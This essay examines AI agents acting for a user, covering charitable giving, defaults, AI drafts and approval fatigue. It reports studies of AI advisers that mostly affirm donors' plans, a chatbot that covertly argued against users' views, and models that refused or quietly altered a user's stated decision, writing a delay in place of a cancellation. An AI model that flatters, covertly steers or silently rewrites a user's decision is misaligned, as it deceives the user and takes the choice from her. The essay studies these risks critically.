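Secretaries have accepted meetings for their bosses for generations, and calendar software does it whenever a slot is free. For most meetings, no one needs to worry about whether this amounts to a promise. When an assistant accepts a budget meeting for her boss, everyone understands that the time is free and that the meeting may still move.

John Rawls's theory of promises helps explain why this works. He thought a promise depends on a shared practice, much as a home run depends on the rules of baseball. Offices have a long-standing practice of letting assistants answer for other people, and those who work there know how much weight to give an acceptance. Couples have a similar practice, so a husband who tells the hosts "we'd love to come" commits his wife to dinner, and he has to explain himself to her if she had other plans.

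If AI agents answered most invitations, friends and neighbours could develop a similar practice and might learn to take "yes" as "probably". Nobody would then be misled, but the neighbour needs to know whether to put off his cousin. Scanlon discusses a friend who has broken so many promises that people no longer expect him to keep the next one. An agent's acceptance could come to give about as little assurance as that friend's promises, and the neighbour would have to ring Ruth to find out whether she was coming.

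He also wants to know whether Ruth is willing to spend her Saturday on him. Seana Shiffrin argues that people need the power to commit themselves to have close relationships on terms of equal respect. Ruth's own commitment matters more for some invitations than for others. A couple planning a wedding for 200 people mostly need a headcount for the caterer, so an agent that knows Ruth wants to go can accept for her. If they ask her to make a speech, they will want her to answer them herself.

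## What happens to generosity when an agent handles the giving?

A charity has little reason to care whether Ruth or her agent sent the money, though a couple getting married may care whether she accepted their invitation herself. The people her money is meant to help need her to give a decent amount to a charity that uses it well. Her agent might choose charities better than she does and still leave those people worse off, if she gives less once the choice is no longer hers.

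### Why an agent might choose better

Choosing charities well takes time and knowledge that most donors don't have. Ruth would have to find out what each charity would do with another $100, how many people that would reach, and whether somebody else would help them anyway. Few people do this much work to give away $1,000 a year.

Some charities can do much more good than others with the same amount of money. Giving What We Can's *Comparing charities* compares a $15 gift to Toys for Tots, which buys one child a toy, with the same gift to Evidence Action's Safe Water Program, which gives ten children clean water for a year. Giving What We Can is an advocacy group and presumably picked striking examples. Ruth might have good reasons for wanting a child in her own town to have a toy. But if she only wants to help children and doesn't mind where they live, she could do much more with her $15.

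Donors also waste money by splitting it among similar charities. In Null's *Warm Glow, Information, and Inefficient Charitable Giving*, more than 200 real donors divided a gift between a charity they already supported and several international development charities. Most gave to more than one of the development charities, although these had similar missions and some attracted more matching funds than others. In a hypothetical example, if a sponsor adds $3 to every dollar given to one charity and $1 to every dollar given to another, a donor who gives $50 to each raises $300 in total. Giving all $100 to the first would raise $400. Unless she has a reason to prefer the second charity, a competent agent would prevent this mistake.

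### Warm glow

Donors may not welcome an agent's help if they care about more than results. The economist James Andreoni gave the best-known reason to think they do. A donor who wants only for children to have mosquito nets should give a dollar less whenever somebody else gives a dollar more, because the children get the same number of nets. Real donors mostly don't cut their gifts by that much. Andreoni's explanation was that they also get satisfaction from the act of giving itself, which he called warm glow.

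In Andreoni's model, a donor's well-being depends on three things, written U(x, G, g), where x is what she has left to spend on herself, G is the total that everyone gives, and g is her own gift. A donor who feels a warm glow values g for its own sake as well as for what it adds to G. Crumpler and Grossman tested for this by telling participants that every dollar they gave to a charity would reduce the experimenters' donation by a dollar, so the charity would receive the same amount regardless. Most participants still gave.

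The model alone doesn't imply that a donor who hands over the choice will feel less warm glow and so give less, because Ruth's gift is still $1,000 whoever picks the charity. People who make this common prediction are also assuming that part of the pleasure comes from choosing where the money goes. Some brain research suggests that it does. Harbaugh and colleagues, cited in *Getting the Rich and Powerful to Give* (Kessler, Milkman and Zhang, 2018), found more activity in the brain's pleasure centres when people had the option to donate than when they had to hand the money over. But Ruth has already chosen to give, and is letting software pick only the recipient.

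### Do donors give less when they can't choose?

Butera and Houser (2018), in *Delegating altruism*, tested the prediction in a laboratory with real donations. They varied how much money and control over the gift people had to give up in order to give effectively. In some conditions an algorithm made the decision, which guaranteed an efficient recipient but limited the donor's say in the choice. People did not give less in those conditions. Donors could also join giving groups, a weaker form of delegation, and these attracted people who would not otherwise have made an informed donation.

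Butera and Houser's 2016 version of *Delegating Altruism* also found that people with more control reported more warm glow. So people may enjoy choosing a charity without needing that enjoyment to give.

This is encouraging for someone who wants an agent to handle her donations, but the algorithm came with a guarantee that no AI agent can offer. Donors knew they would get an efficient charity, which may have made up for losing some control. Ruth would have to trust that her agent had chosen well. In experiments by Hüholt and Szech, some people left a choice between charities to an AI, but the researchers fixed the amounts and paid for the donations, so the results can't show whether those people would then have given less.

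Evidence from real fundraising is less favourable to delegation. *Empowering Donors* (Esterzon, Lemmens and Van den Bergh, 2023) reports that revenue rose by 42% when a charity let donors choose which of its projects to fund. The research included a field study with more than 40,000 donors. But *Let Me Think About It* (Yeganloo, Moran and Jafri, 2025) describes an online experiment in which 2,248 people gave an average of £1.59 out of £2.50, and a longer list of charities raised donations by only about 4 pence.

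The effect may depend on who the donor is. Kessler and colleagues worked with the University of Pennsylvania, which asked 32,174 alumni for money. Half got a reply card that asked them to tick the university's most important priority, such as financial aid. Their answer didn't affect where the money went, but among donors in the richest neighbourhoods, the average gift was $463 with the question and $192 without it. The researchers found no such effect among the other 95%.

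That result rests on very few donors. Only about 3% of the rich group gave anything, roughly 29 people with the question and 24 without it. The even bigger effect among company directors comes from about 25 donors in total. The direction may be right, but I would not rely on the size of either effect.

Even if donors give less when somebody else chooses the charity, their gifts can still do more good. If choosing raises gifts by 42%, giving up the choice lowers them by about 30%, since 1 / 1.42 is 0.70. Ruth's $1,000 would become about $700. To make up the difference, her agent would have to find charities that do at least 42% more good per dollar, which seems achievable if charities differ even a fraction as much as Giving What We Can believes. This assumes that the agent uses Ruth's definition of "good".

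Donors may also hold back for reasons unrelated to warm glow. Chlaß (2015) studied giving through intermediaries who could pay themselves out of the donations. When an intermediary was involved, 41% of donors gave less, while 59% gave as much or more. Ruth might also give less if she suspected that the company behind her agent took a cut. Chen's *Intermediated Social Preferences* reports an online experiment in which people splitting a bonus with another worker were less generous when they heard that a new algorithm might carry out the split. They still made their own decision, so they may have felt less responsible for the result.

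### Does a delegated gift lead to more giving?

Some companies give to charity whenever a customer buys something. Kassirer, Jordan and Kouchaki (2023), in *Giving-by-proxy triggers subsequent charitable behavior*, studied what people do after somebody has donated on their behalf. Across five preregistered studies with 3,255 people, they found that people behaved more charitably afterward. The donations could instead have made people more selfish, because feeling virtuous can seem to entitle people to a little self-indulgence.

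Kellogg Insight's *A Company Has Donated on Your Behalf!* (2023) describes one of the experiments, in which 756 people solved word puzzles. Some earned a bonus for a charity they had picked, some for a charity the researchers had picked, and the rest earned no charity bonus. Participants could then express interest in future studies that would pay bonuses to charity instead of to them. Of those who had picked the charity themselves, 29.8% expressed interest, compared with 27% of those whose charity the researchers had picked and 17.4% of those with no charity bonus.

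In another experiment, 603 people bought something from Amazon with a gift card. Half of them shopped through AmazonSmile, a now-closed programme that gave money to charity when customers bought things. Everyone then entered a raffle for $50 and said whether they would donate half the prize if they won. In the AmazonSmile group, 39.5% said yes, compared with 29.2% of the others.

The researchers attribute this to people taking "charitable credit" for the donation, meaning they thought it made them look charitable. They took about as much credit when someone else had picked the charity. If the same is true when an agent picks, Ruth could let hers choose and still feel generous, which might make her more willing to help the neighbour.

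But these participants knew about the donation and made their next choice soon afterwards. If an agent pays a charity overnight and files the receipt, Ruth may not notice, and then she can't take credit for the donation. A short message about where the money went might change that.

The donations in these experiments also cost the participants nothing, whereas Ruth's come out of her own account. Heger's *Altruism begets altruism* describes research by Gneezy and colleagues in which people who had to donate at their own expense later behaved more honestly than people whose donation was free. Ruth's gifts might therefore affect her more than a company's would, provided she still feels that she is paying.

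### An adviser that agrees with the donor

Ruth could also keep the decision and ask an AI for advice. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how they would split the prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation. The researchers would carry out the winner's decision. They randomly assigned people to discuss the split with ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant before deciding, or to decide without a discussion. About 420 people decided on a donation, and the rest of the final sample of 572 were human advisers.

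| Adviser | Average donation | Chats in which the adviser affirmed the donor's plan | Average amount suggested, if any |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ChatGPT-5.5** | £25.8 | 87% | £36.7 |
| **Another participant** | £28.3 | 47% | £35.9 |
| **Nobody** | £30.4 | – | – |

The differences in donations could easily be due to chance, but that isn't strong evidence that AI advice has no effect. A rough calculation from the published margins of error suggests that talking to ChatGPT could have lowered the average gift by as much as £10 or raised it by about £1. The researchers calculated that the results were only 2.4 times as likely if AI advice had no effect as they were if it had an effect.

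Participants rated ChatGPT much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and it wrote about eight times as many words per chat. ChatGPT never openly challenged a donor's plan, and human advisers did so in only 3% of chats. The 87% includes chats in which ChatGPT built its advice on the donor's plan without praising it, so it wasn't always flattering people. But a donor who hoped to hear that her first idea was fine would usually have heard it.

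When the researchers had the model make the decision on its own, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 queries. But in conversation, it suggested a specific amount in about 64% of chats, and those suggestions averaged £36.7, almost the same as the human advisers'. Maier and colleagues think the human advisers resembled the donors because both came from the same population, while the model came to resemble the donors by accommodating their views.

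If that is right, Ruth may learn little from asking an agent how much to give. It may offer equally sensible reasons for $200 or $2,000, depending on which she mentions. She could come away more confident in a figure that nobody had examined. The model's suggestions averaged more than people finally gave, but they were much closer to people's views than to the answer the model gave alone.

An agent with full control of the money is harder to predict. While Ruth is asleep, it has no conversation to adapt to, so it might act more like the model did alone. It might also repeat the pattern of her past donations, including her mistakes. A developer who tested it only with isolated questions could be misled either way.

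### When the AI is raising the money

AI can make people more generous when somebody instructs it to. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any of it to Save the Children. Some first chatted with Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to explain concretely what donations achieve. Others chatted with one of 18 professional canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

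The researchers contacted the participants again about four and a half months later and asked them to make another donation decision. By then, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect. The AI had raised more money on the day, but there was no sign that it had made anyone more generous.

The model in the lottery experiment had no instructions to raise money and mostly went along with the donor. The two experiments also used different charities and sums, so they aren't a clean comparison. Still, they suggest that an AI's effect on giving depends heavily on whether it works for the donor or the charity.

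Donors may soon deal with both kinds. In Smirnov's *Agentic Giving* (2026), a co-founder of Fundraise Up, which sells fundraising software to charities, describes four services that an AI could provide:

- recommend a charity and open its donation page
- fill in the donation form for the donor to review
- submit the gift once the donor has authorised it
- change, pause or cancel a regular gift

This is marketing, and it is mostly about the future. Smirnov concedes that donating through an agent is "not yet the standard donor journey", and his company is still building the infrastructure. He argues for agent-made donations but doesn't show that they raise more money or do more good.

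He also says an agent only carries out what the donor already intends, but his example makes this doubtful. Maya wants to help families who lost their homes in a flood. Her assistant asks whether she cares more about emergency shelter or long-term rebuilding, then tells her about three organisations, and she gives $50 a month to one of them. Maya chose shelter, set the amount and confirmed the payment. But she started with only a wish to help, and the assistant decided which three charities she heard about.

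Smirnov advises charities to keep clear and current information online, because an agent won't complete a donation to an organisation it can't verify. That refusal would protect donors from fraud, but it could also steer money towards charities that are good at describing themselves. The agent might never consider a small group that runs an excellent shelter but neglects its website. It would then lose some of its advantage over Ruth, who may have heard about the shelter from a friend.

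Fundraise Up is also testing an AI fundraiser that would explain a campaign and answer donors' questions. If Ruth talks to a persuasive fundraiser and then asks her own agent whether to give, an agent that mostly agrees with her will offer little protection.

### A yearly rule, a monthly review or full delegation

Ruth could divide the work with her agent in several ways, and no experiment has compared them directly.

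| Arrangement | What Ruth does | Money moved | Attention kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Yearly rule** | Sets the total, the causes and their shares every January | Steady, and she can't forget to give | One serious session a year |
| **Monthly review** | Approves or changes a proposal for about $83 | More if choosing motivates her, less if she skips months | Twelve short looks, if she reads the proposals |
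| **Full delegation** | Sets a spending limit | Up to the agent, but possibly the most good per dollar | None required |

The yearly rule best suits people who mean to give more than they do. According to ideas42's *Best of Intentions* (2018), people think they should give 6.1% of their income but give 3.0%. For someone who earns $40,000, those shares are $2,440 and $1,200. If she sets the percentage in January, her agent can pay it all year, and she doesn't have to find the willpower again each month.

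She probably loses little enthusiasm by not choosing every time. Esterzon and colleagues found that donors who gave a fixed amount every month hardly reacted to the chance to pick a project. But people who set up regular payments may never have cared much about picking, so a donor who enjoys it could still lose interest after switching to a rule.

A monthly review suits that donor better. The donors who responded most to choosing were the most engaged, those who gave larger or more frequent gifts. But every review is also a chance to put off giving. If Ruth skips three months, she gives $750 instead of $1,000, and she would have to give a third more in each of the other nine to make up the difference. If the agent pays whenever she doesn't answer, her donations continue, but she may stop reading the proposals.

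Full delegation makes most sense for someone who knows what she wants her giving to achieve and doesn't much care how. Even then, she has to tell the agent what counts as doing good, and check the results occasionally in case her priorities have changed.

Ruth could combine the arrangements by putting $900 under a yearly rule and keeping $100 to give away herself whenever a friend's fundraiser or a story in the news moves her. The $100 might do less good than the rest, but she would have to notice a need and decide what to do about it without a suggestion from her agent.

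## Is a choice still the user's if the agent frames it and the user approves?

In a monthly review, Ruth's agent proposes giving $50 for malaria nets and $33 to a local food bank, and she can approve the plan, change it or ignore it. The agent can handle presents and replies the same way, showing her one scarf with a "buy" button or a finished letter with a "send" button. Ruth makes the final decision each time, but the agent has already chosen what to propose.

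Choice architecture is how options are presented, including their order, their wording and what happens if the person does nothing. Every shop has to make these decisions, since some scarf must hang nearest the door, but a shopper can walk past that scarf and see the others. If an agent shows Ruth only one scarf, she has to ask to learn what it left out.

### Why people stick with defaults

A default is the option that takes effect unless the person chooses otherwise. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, 2021) gives two well-known examples. When enrollment in a pension plan was the default, 86% of new employees joined, compared with 50% when they had to sign up. In an experiment on organ donation, 82% of people agreed to donate when donating was the default, compared with 42% when the default was not to donate.

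Another group in the donation experiment had no default and had to choose, and 79% of them agreed. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from people who would have said yes if someone had made them choose. An agent could have a similar effect by leaving out a question. If it never asks whether Ruth wants to visit her friend, she may not go, even though she would have said yes.

Defaults work in three ways, according to Behavioral Scientist's *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*. They save effort, they suggest a recommendation from whoever set them, and they make people feel the option is already theirs, so switching feels like a loss. All three could lead Ruth to approve the scarf. Accepting it takes one tap, the agent seems to recommend it for her sister, and once Ruth has pictured her sister wearing it, a different scarf has to be better to replace it.

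People may be especially likely to take a default as a recommendation when an agent chooses it. A pension default is the same for every employee, but Ruth knows that her agent has read years of her messages, so she has some reason to think it picked the scarf to suit her sister.

Once Ruth has decided to send a present, the proposed scarf works much like a default, because every alternative takes more effort. Strictly speaking, a proposal is a default only if the agent goes ahead with it when the user doesn't answer.

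### How much do defaults and nudges change?

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found that defaults had an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, though the effect varied a lot between studies. For choices between two options, Columbia Business School puts this at about 27 percentage points, roughly the gap between 37% of people picking an option and 63%. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* found a similar average of 0.58 from 14 results, but with a wide uncertainty range of 0.17 to 1.00.

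Defaults are one kind of nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that steers people without taking options away. The evidence for nudges in general is much weaker than the evidence for defaults. An influential meta-analysis by Mertens and colleagues, described in *Emotion Beyond Bias*, covered more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. But journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, which inflates such averages. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) corrected for this in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* and found no remaining evidence that nudges work on average. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) state their conclusion in their title, *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*.

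Trials run by government nudge units help show how large the inflation might be. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* describes a comparison by DellaVigna and Linos, who had access to the units' full records. Nudges reported in academic journals raised take-up by an average of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points in 126 trials by two nudge units, covering 23 million people.

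Defaults may still work. The corrected average combines them with reminders, labels and many other interventions, and some nudges can work well even when the average is near zero. But White notes that recent research has found smaller and less consistent effects for defaults too.

In a field experiment on a German donation website, economists led by Steffen Altmann varied the amount already filled in on the form. The preset amount strongly affected what individual donors gave, but it didn't change the total raised. The site also asked for an optional contribution towards its own costs, and a higher preset for that contribution did raise more money. Donors may care less about this contribution than about the gift they came to make.

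That pattern suggests an agent's proposals will matter most when the user has no firm views. Ruth will probably take the malaria charity on the screen if she has never thought about which one to support, but a preset $83 may hardly affect her if she has firm views about how much to give.

### When the agent writes the first draft

Drafts also give people a starting point, and several experiments have measured how far people move from it. *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026) studied 175 full-time workers in Japan and the US. Each wrote three emails to an imaginary boss, such as a request for leave at short notice. They wrote the first alone. For the other two, they could call up an AI draft, which was direct for one email and apologetic and indirect for the other.

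On average, 87% to 95% of the words people sent came from the draft, even though everyone first saw a message asking whether they were sure they wanted to send the email to their boss. Among American participants, the share was 94.5% with the direct draft and 93.7% with the apologetic one, although the apologetic style was much further from how they wrote alone.

The boss was imaginary, so participants had little reason to spend time editing. The percentages also cover only people who asked for a draft both times. Fifty of the 139 Americans didn't, and one who wrote both emails unaided said it felt "more genuine". People who care most about their own wording may avoid drafts, unless the agent writes one before they ask.

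Suggestions can also affect what people say and believe. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant, based on the older model GPT-3, that the researchers had set up to favour one side. They were about twice as likely to argue for that side as people who wrote alone.

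On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant. The assistant had a larger effect on people who wrote quickly, but the effect was still clear among those who spent four to six minutes on five sentences. In a survey afterwards, 45% of people with the pro-social-media assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Only 30% of people whose own views differed from the assistant's suggestions noticed that the suggestions were unbalanced.

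In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) replayed writing sessions to 19 participants and asked what they had been thinking, then analysed logs from 1,291 sessions. The AI's suggestions often arrived before people had finished working out what they thought. They judged the ideas on the screen and built on those they agreed with, instead of coming up with their own. Topics from the suggestions turned up in their essays even when they hadn't accepted the suggested text. They still felt in full control because they could always edit the result.

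Ruth would lose something different here than if she sent the letter unread. She might read every line of the agent's draft, cut what she doesn't mean, and still write about the father's long illness because the draft began there. Without the draft, she might have remembered his terrible singing. Although everything in the letter would be true, the agent would have chosen its subject.

A warning may not be enough to prevent this. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* describes later research by some of the same people. Biased autocomplete suggestions shifted attitudes on questions such as the death penalty, even among participants who didn't use the suggested text. Telling participants before or after the task that the AI was biased didn't reduce the shift.

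### Can an agent quietly change the user's mind?

Even if biased suggestions can shift opinions in a few minutes, there is good reason to doubt that an agent Ruth uses for months could remake her views without her noticing. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to use different chatbots. One argued covertly against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. After eight weeks, it had moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a two-way question about the policy. A single openly persuasive conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

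The open conversation may have worked better because it left room for more arguments, whereas a chatbot that waits for a topic to come up and tries not to be noticed can't supply much information. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) traced AI's advantage over champion debaters and other skilled persuaders to how much information it supplies and how fast.

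*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) also found that models were much more persuasive when instructed to argue for a side, and had no detectable effect when they only provided information. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the persuasive power of AI in experiments has yet to show up in the real world.

These results are hard to reconcile with the writing experiments, but the situations differ. The writing assistant offered one-sided text throughout the task, and the survey followed within minutes. The covert chatbot had to change opinions people already held, and it could try only when they raised the subject. At least for settled political views, eight weeks of realistic use is better evidence than a few minutes of writing.

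Changing a choice can be easier than changing an opinion. If Ruth doesn't much mind which color scarf she buys, an agent can get her to buy the green one just by showing it to her, without changing what she thinks of green or blue.

In a trial with about 4,000 Americans, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026, *What Would Jeeves Do?*) found something similar with money. Some participants talked with an AI assistant for up to five minutes about inflation and their household budgets. The assistant generally recommended spending less. Its advice changed how people's expectations about inflation affected their planned and actual spending, but left their understanding of the economics largely unchanged. They may have been right to follow the advice, but like the shopkeeper who gives the right change because somebody told him to, they did so without gaining much grasp of the reasons for it.

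Users may also resist an AI less than they would a person. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, with an AI that some of them believed was a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less, and it persuaded them more. Apparently, many people see no point in arguing with something whose position they think is fixed. If Ruth feels the same about her agent's proposals, she may accept one that she would have questioned had her brother made it, even though the agent will usually replace a scarf as soon as she objects.

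### Why approval can become empty

An approval checkpoint protects Ruth only if she reads the proposals carefully, but she delegated to save attention. Suppose, with invented numbers, that her agent sends her 20 proposals a week and that one in 100 contains a mistake she would want to catch. If she spends 30 seconds on each proposal, she will spend nearly nine hours a year and find about ten mistakes, or one for every 50 minutes of reading. If most of those mistakes are as minor as ordering too many eggs, it would be sensible for her to stop reading, but then she would also approve a letter to her friend without reading it.

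The agent's successes make this more likely. *Intelligent AI Delegation* recommends matching trust to a delegate's real abilities, which is difficult when one agent does so many different things. A hundred correct grocery orders are little evidence that the agent can judge what a bereaved friend wants to hear. But Ruth's habit of tapping "approve" on grocery orders can carry over to messages to her friend, especially if both requests look the same on her phone.

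This habit can lead to what research on organisations calls a "zone of indifference", a range of instructions that people follow without critical thought or moral scrutiny because they accept the authority of whoever gives them. An assistant whose boss asks her to book a flight doesn't usually consider whether the trip is a good idea. *Intelligent AI Delegation* applies this idea to AI agents and raises the concern that a chain of them could pass along a harmful request without any of them questioning it.

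Ruth gives her agent instructions, but on an approval screen the roles partly reverse. The agent proposes, and Ruth only has to go along with it. If she has come to treat the agent as the expert on presents, she may approve anything in the usual price range and style. This takes the idea beyond its original use. It might explain careless approval, but the effect hasn't been measured. It is consistent with the behavior of the workers who confirmed that they were sure and sent their boss an email made up almost entirely of someone else's words.

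Some indifference is harmless and probably necessary, because nobody could delegate anything if she had to think hard about every loaf of bread. But Ruth never decides how wide her zone of indifference should be. It grows with each proposal that turns out fine, and she may not discover that it includes her friend until a bad letter has gone out.

### When the user changes her mind

An agent that knows its user well can also misstate her decision. Suppose Ruth has told her agent for months that she wants to be a good neighbour, and then asks it to write that she can no longer feed the neighbour's cat. The agent might write that she needs "a short break". If she approves the message in a hurry, the neighbour will expect her back soon.

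In *When History Overrides Intent* (October 2026), Yang tested what people do in such cases. 360 people in the US imagined investing $10,000 in a start-up and worked with an AI assistant on a letter urging others to invest. The lead investor then withdrew $6,000. Participants chose to pull out completely, signed a statement explaining why, and told the assistant to write a letter cancelling their investment. Yang had scripted the assistant's replies and randomly assigned participants to different versions.

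| What the assistant did | Sent a cancellation letter | Sent a letter that only suspended the investment | Sent nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrote the cancellation letter** | 88% | 0% | 12% |
| **Asked whether they wanted its view first** | 61% | 0% | 39% |
| **Openly questioned or resisted the decision (three versions)** | 47–60% | 0% | 40–53% |
| **Wrote a suspension letter without pointing out the change** | 12% | 75% | 13% |

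Of the 60 people who got the altered letter, 45 sent it. They rated the assistant as no more likely to have questioned their decision or tried to change their mind than did people whose assistant had done as they asked. An agency could see these figures as a success, because people sent a letter about as often as when the assistant obeyed.

Fewer people were clearly misled than the 75% suggests. When Yang asked at the end what they wanted, 34 of the 45 said suspension and 11 said cancellation. Even when the assistant complied, 43% of people preferred suspension by the end, which means many weren't very attached to the decision the scenario had led them to. Some may have read the altered letter and liked it, while others may have adopted the decision because they had already sent the letter. We can't tell from the experiment which happened. Participants also couldn't edit the letter themselves,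 though they could ask for changes or hold it back.

Real models sometimes behave like the scripted assistant. Yang had six of them talk a founder through the concerns about taking a company public. The founder then decided to keep the company private and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses carried out that decision. In 45, the model didn't provide the email, and in 36 it wrote one announcing something else, such as a delay. Claude Sonnet 4.6 withheld the email in all 15 of its responses, while GPT-5.4 changed the decision in 13 of its 15.

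In another scenario, about rehiring a dismissed employee, 71 of the models' 197 messages contained changes nobody had asked for. Most only softened the wording. When Yang gave the same instructions without any earlier conversation, the five models still available wrote every message requested, so the history, not the request, seems to have caused the refusals. The long conversations were designed to produce a conflict, so they don't show how often an agent with months of memory would do this to Ruth.

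*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses that process by deceiving them. An assistant that objects openly is trying to persuade, while one that slips a different decision into the letter gives the user no reasons to consider, though it may not intend to deceive. If Ruth's agent thinks she will regret abandoning the cat, telling her so would be more respectful than changing the letter, even if it might annoy her.

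### Nudges, autonomy and boosts

Long before there were AI agents, people argued about whether a well-meant default respects the person it steers. Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar who popularised nudges with the economist Richard Thaler, points out that nobody can avoid choice architecture. A pension scheme, for example, needs some rule for employees who never fill in the form. Since the design will influence people anyway, Sunstein thinks it should make them better off by their own standards and leave them free to choose differently.

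The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch object that keeping every option open isn't enough. If a nudge works because people are lazy or inattentive, someone else is shaping the decision in place of their own deliberation, even if they end up with a good pension. It also matters whether the influence is deliberate. Rain may keep Ruth from visiting her friend, but no one is trying to keep her at home.

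*Emotion Beyond Bias* reports that people's susceptibility to a nudge depends on whether they already wanted the option, not on whether they decide automatically or after reflection. That makes nudges look less like a way of bypassing people's judgment. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* argues that there is credible evidence that nudges are much weaker than their supporters thought. If so, they threaten autonomy less than critics feared, but also do less good.

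Sunstein's defence applies less well to an AI agent than to a pension scheme. A government's default is public and the same for everyone, so journalists and voters can examine it. Ruth's agent can make her a different proposal every day, and nobody else sees it. She is free to choose another scarf, but that freedom is worth less if she doesn't know what the others were. But a personal default can suit her far better than one meant for millions.

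The psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff defend boosting, an alternative to nudging that builds people's competence to make their own decisions. An agent could nudge Ruth by putting "phone your friend" at the top of her list. It could boost her by helping her learn to tell whether a friend wants advice or only company. Ruth would keep that ability even if she cancelled her subscription. But boosts need her time and cooperation, and people often delegate because they have neither to spare. For a pension or an insurance renewal, a good default may serve her better than boosting.

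Sunstein is right that framing alone can't make a choice somebody else's, since a diner who orders from a menu still chooses her own dinner. It matters more whether Ruth's approval depends on what she is approving. If she would have refused a scarf in a colour her sister hates, approving this one expresses some judgment. If she would have approved any scarf under $80, the agent made the choice. By this standard, the American workers showed little judgment about style, since they kept almost as much of a draft that sounded nothing like them as of one that sounded like them.

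Ruth could pass that test, rejecting every ugly scarf, and still never consider that her sister would rather have a visit. The agent has replaced the question of what would please her sister with the question of which scarf to buy, and choosing a scarf carefully doesn't make Ruth return to the original question. She can protect herself by deciding roughly what she wants before she looks at the proposal, so that she has an idea of her own to compare with the scarf.

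### Who benefits from the option that comes first?

So far the agent has only been trying to help, but the company that designed it may earn more from some of Ruth's choices than from others. *Intelligent AI Delegation* discusses the principal-agent problem, which arises when someone acts for another person but has different motives. It suggests that most current AI agents have no hidden agenda. But the companies behind them could still have them order a list of options to serve the companies' commercial interests.

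An effect too small for any one user to notice could still earn the agent's provider a lot of money. Suppose a shop pays the provider $3 for every sale the agent sends it. If putting that shop first changed only 1.4% of purchases, the average effect in the nudge-unit trials, it would redirect 14,000 of every million purchases and earn the provider $42,000. Ruth's sister would still get a nice scarf, so Ruth would have no reason to complain, and she couldn't tell from one purchase that anything had influenced the choice.

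A human assistant who secretly took commission from a shop would betray her employer, and the law generally forbids it. If Ruth found out, she might review everything the assistant had bought for her. With an agent, she would have to compare its proposals to her with those it made to thousands of other people, which only the provider or a regulator could easily do.

Telling users about the commission would be more honest. *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges* lists disclosure of intent as one feature that affects whether a default is legitimate. But disclosure may not weaken the influence much, since people seem roughly as likely to follow a nudge when they know about it. A "sponsored" label would let Ruth object to the arrangement, but she might still buy the first scarf.

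The bias could be harder to spot when it affects which kinds of option appear at all. Shops, florists and gift-box companies can pay for a place on the list. Nobody pays commission when Ruth takes the train to see her sister for the weekend or sits with her friend for an afternoon, so a provider that earned its money from purchases would have little reason to make its agent good at suggesting either.

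## How can an agent keep morally weighty choices with its user?

If Ruth's agent asks her to approve everything, she will soon stop reading what she approves. If it never asks, it makes her moral choices for her. To avoid both, a designer must make the agent interrupt Ruth only for actions that matter, and hand those decisions back to her in a form that gets her to think.

### Why sorting matters

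Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent takes 300 actions a month for Ruth. Sixty are morally weighty, and 2% of those go against her values, which makes 1.2 weighty errors a month. Ruth is willing to do 60 careful reviews a month, and each catches an error 70% of the time.

If the agent picks 60 actions at random for Ruth to review, each weighty action has a one in five chance of being included. On average, she catches 1.2 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.17 errors, and about 1.03 get through. If she spends the same 60 reviews on the weighty actions, she catches 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84, and only 0.36 get through. Over a year, about four errors get through instead of twelve.

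Reviewing all 300 actions could easily be worse. If Ruth skimmed and her catch rate fell to 30%, 0.84 errors would get through. The sorting doesn't have to be perfect. If the agent recognised only 48 of the 60 weighty actions and used the other 12 reviews on groceries, about 0.53 errors would get through.

But Ruth can catch the agent's errors without exercising her own judgment. In nearly 59 of the 60 weighty choices, the agent does something she can live with. If she only checks for mistakes, she approves all of those and never asks herself what she would have done for her sister. If the agent were flawless, she would approve all 60 without judging any of them. Good sorting puts the right choices in front of her, but whether she judges them also depends on how the agent presents them.

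### Three ways to sort

An agent could decide which choices to leave to its user based on the type of task, what the user has told it, or features of the action itself. Each rule leads to different mistakes.

| What the agent is about to do | **Task type:** ask before personal messages, presents and donations | **Stated wishes:** ask about my sister and my grieving friend | **Features:** ask if it commits Ruth, expresses her feelings or is hard to undo |
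|---|---|---|---|
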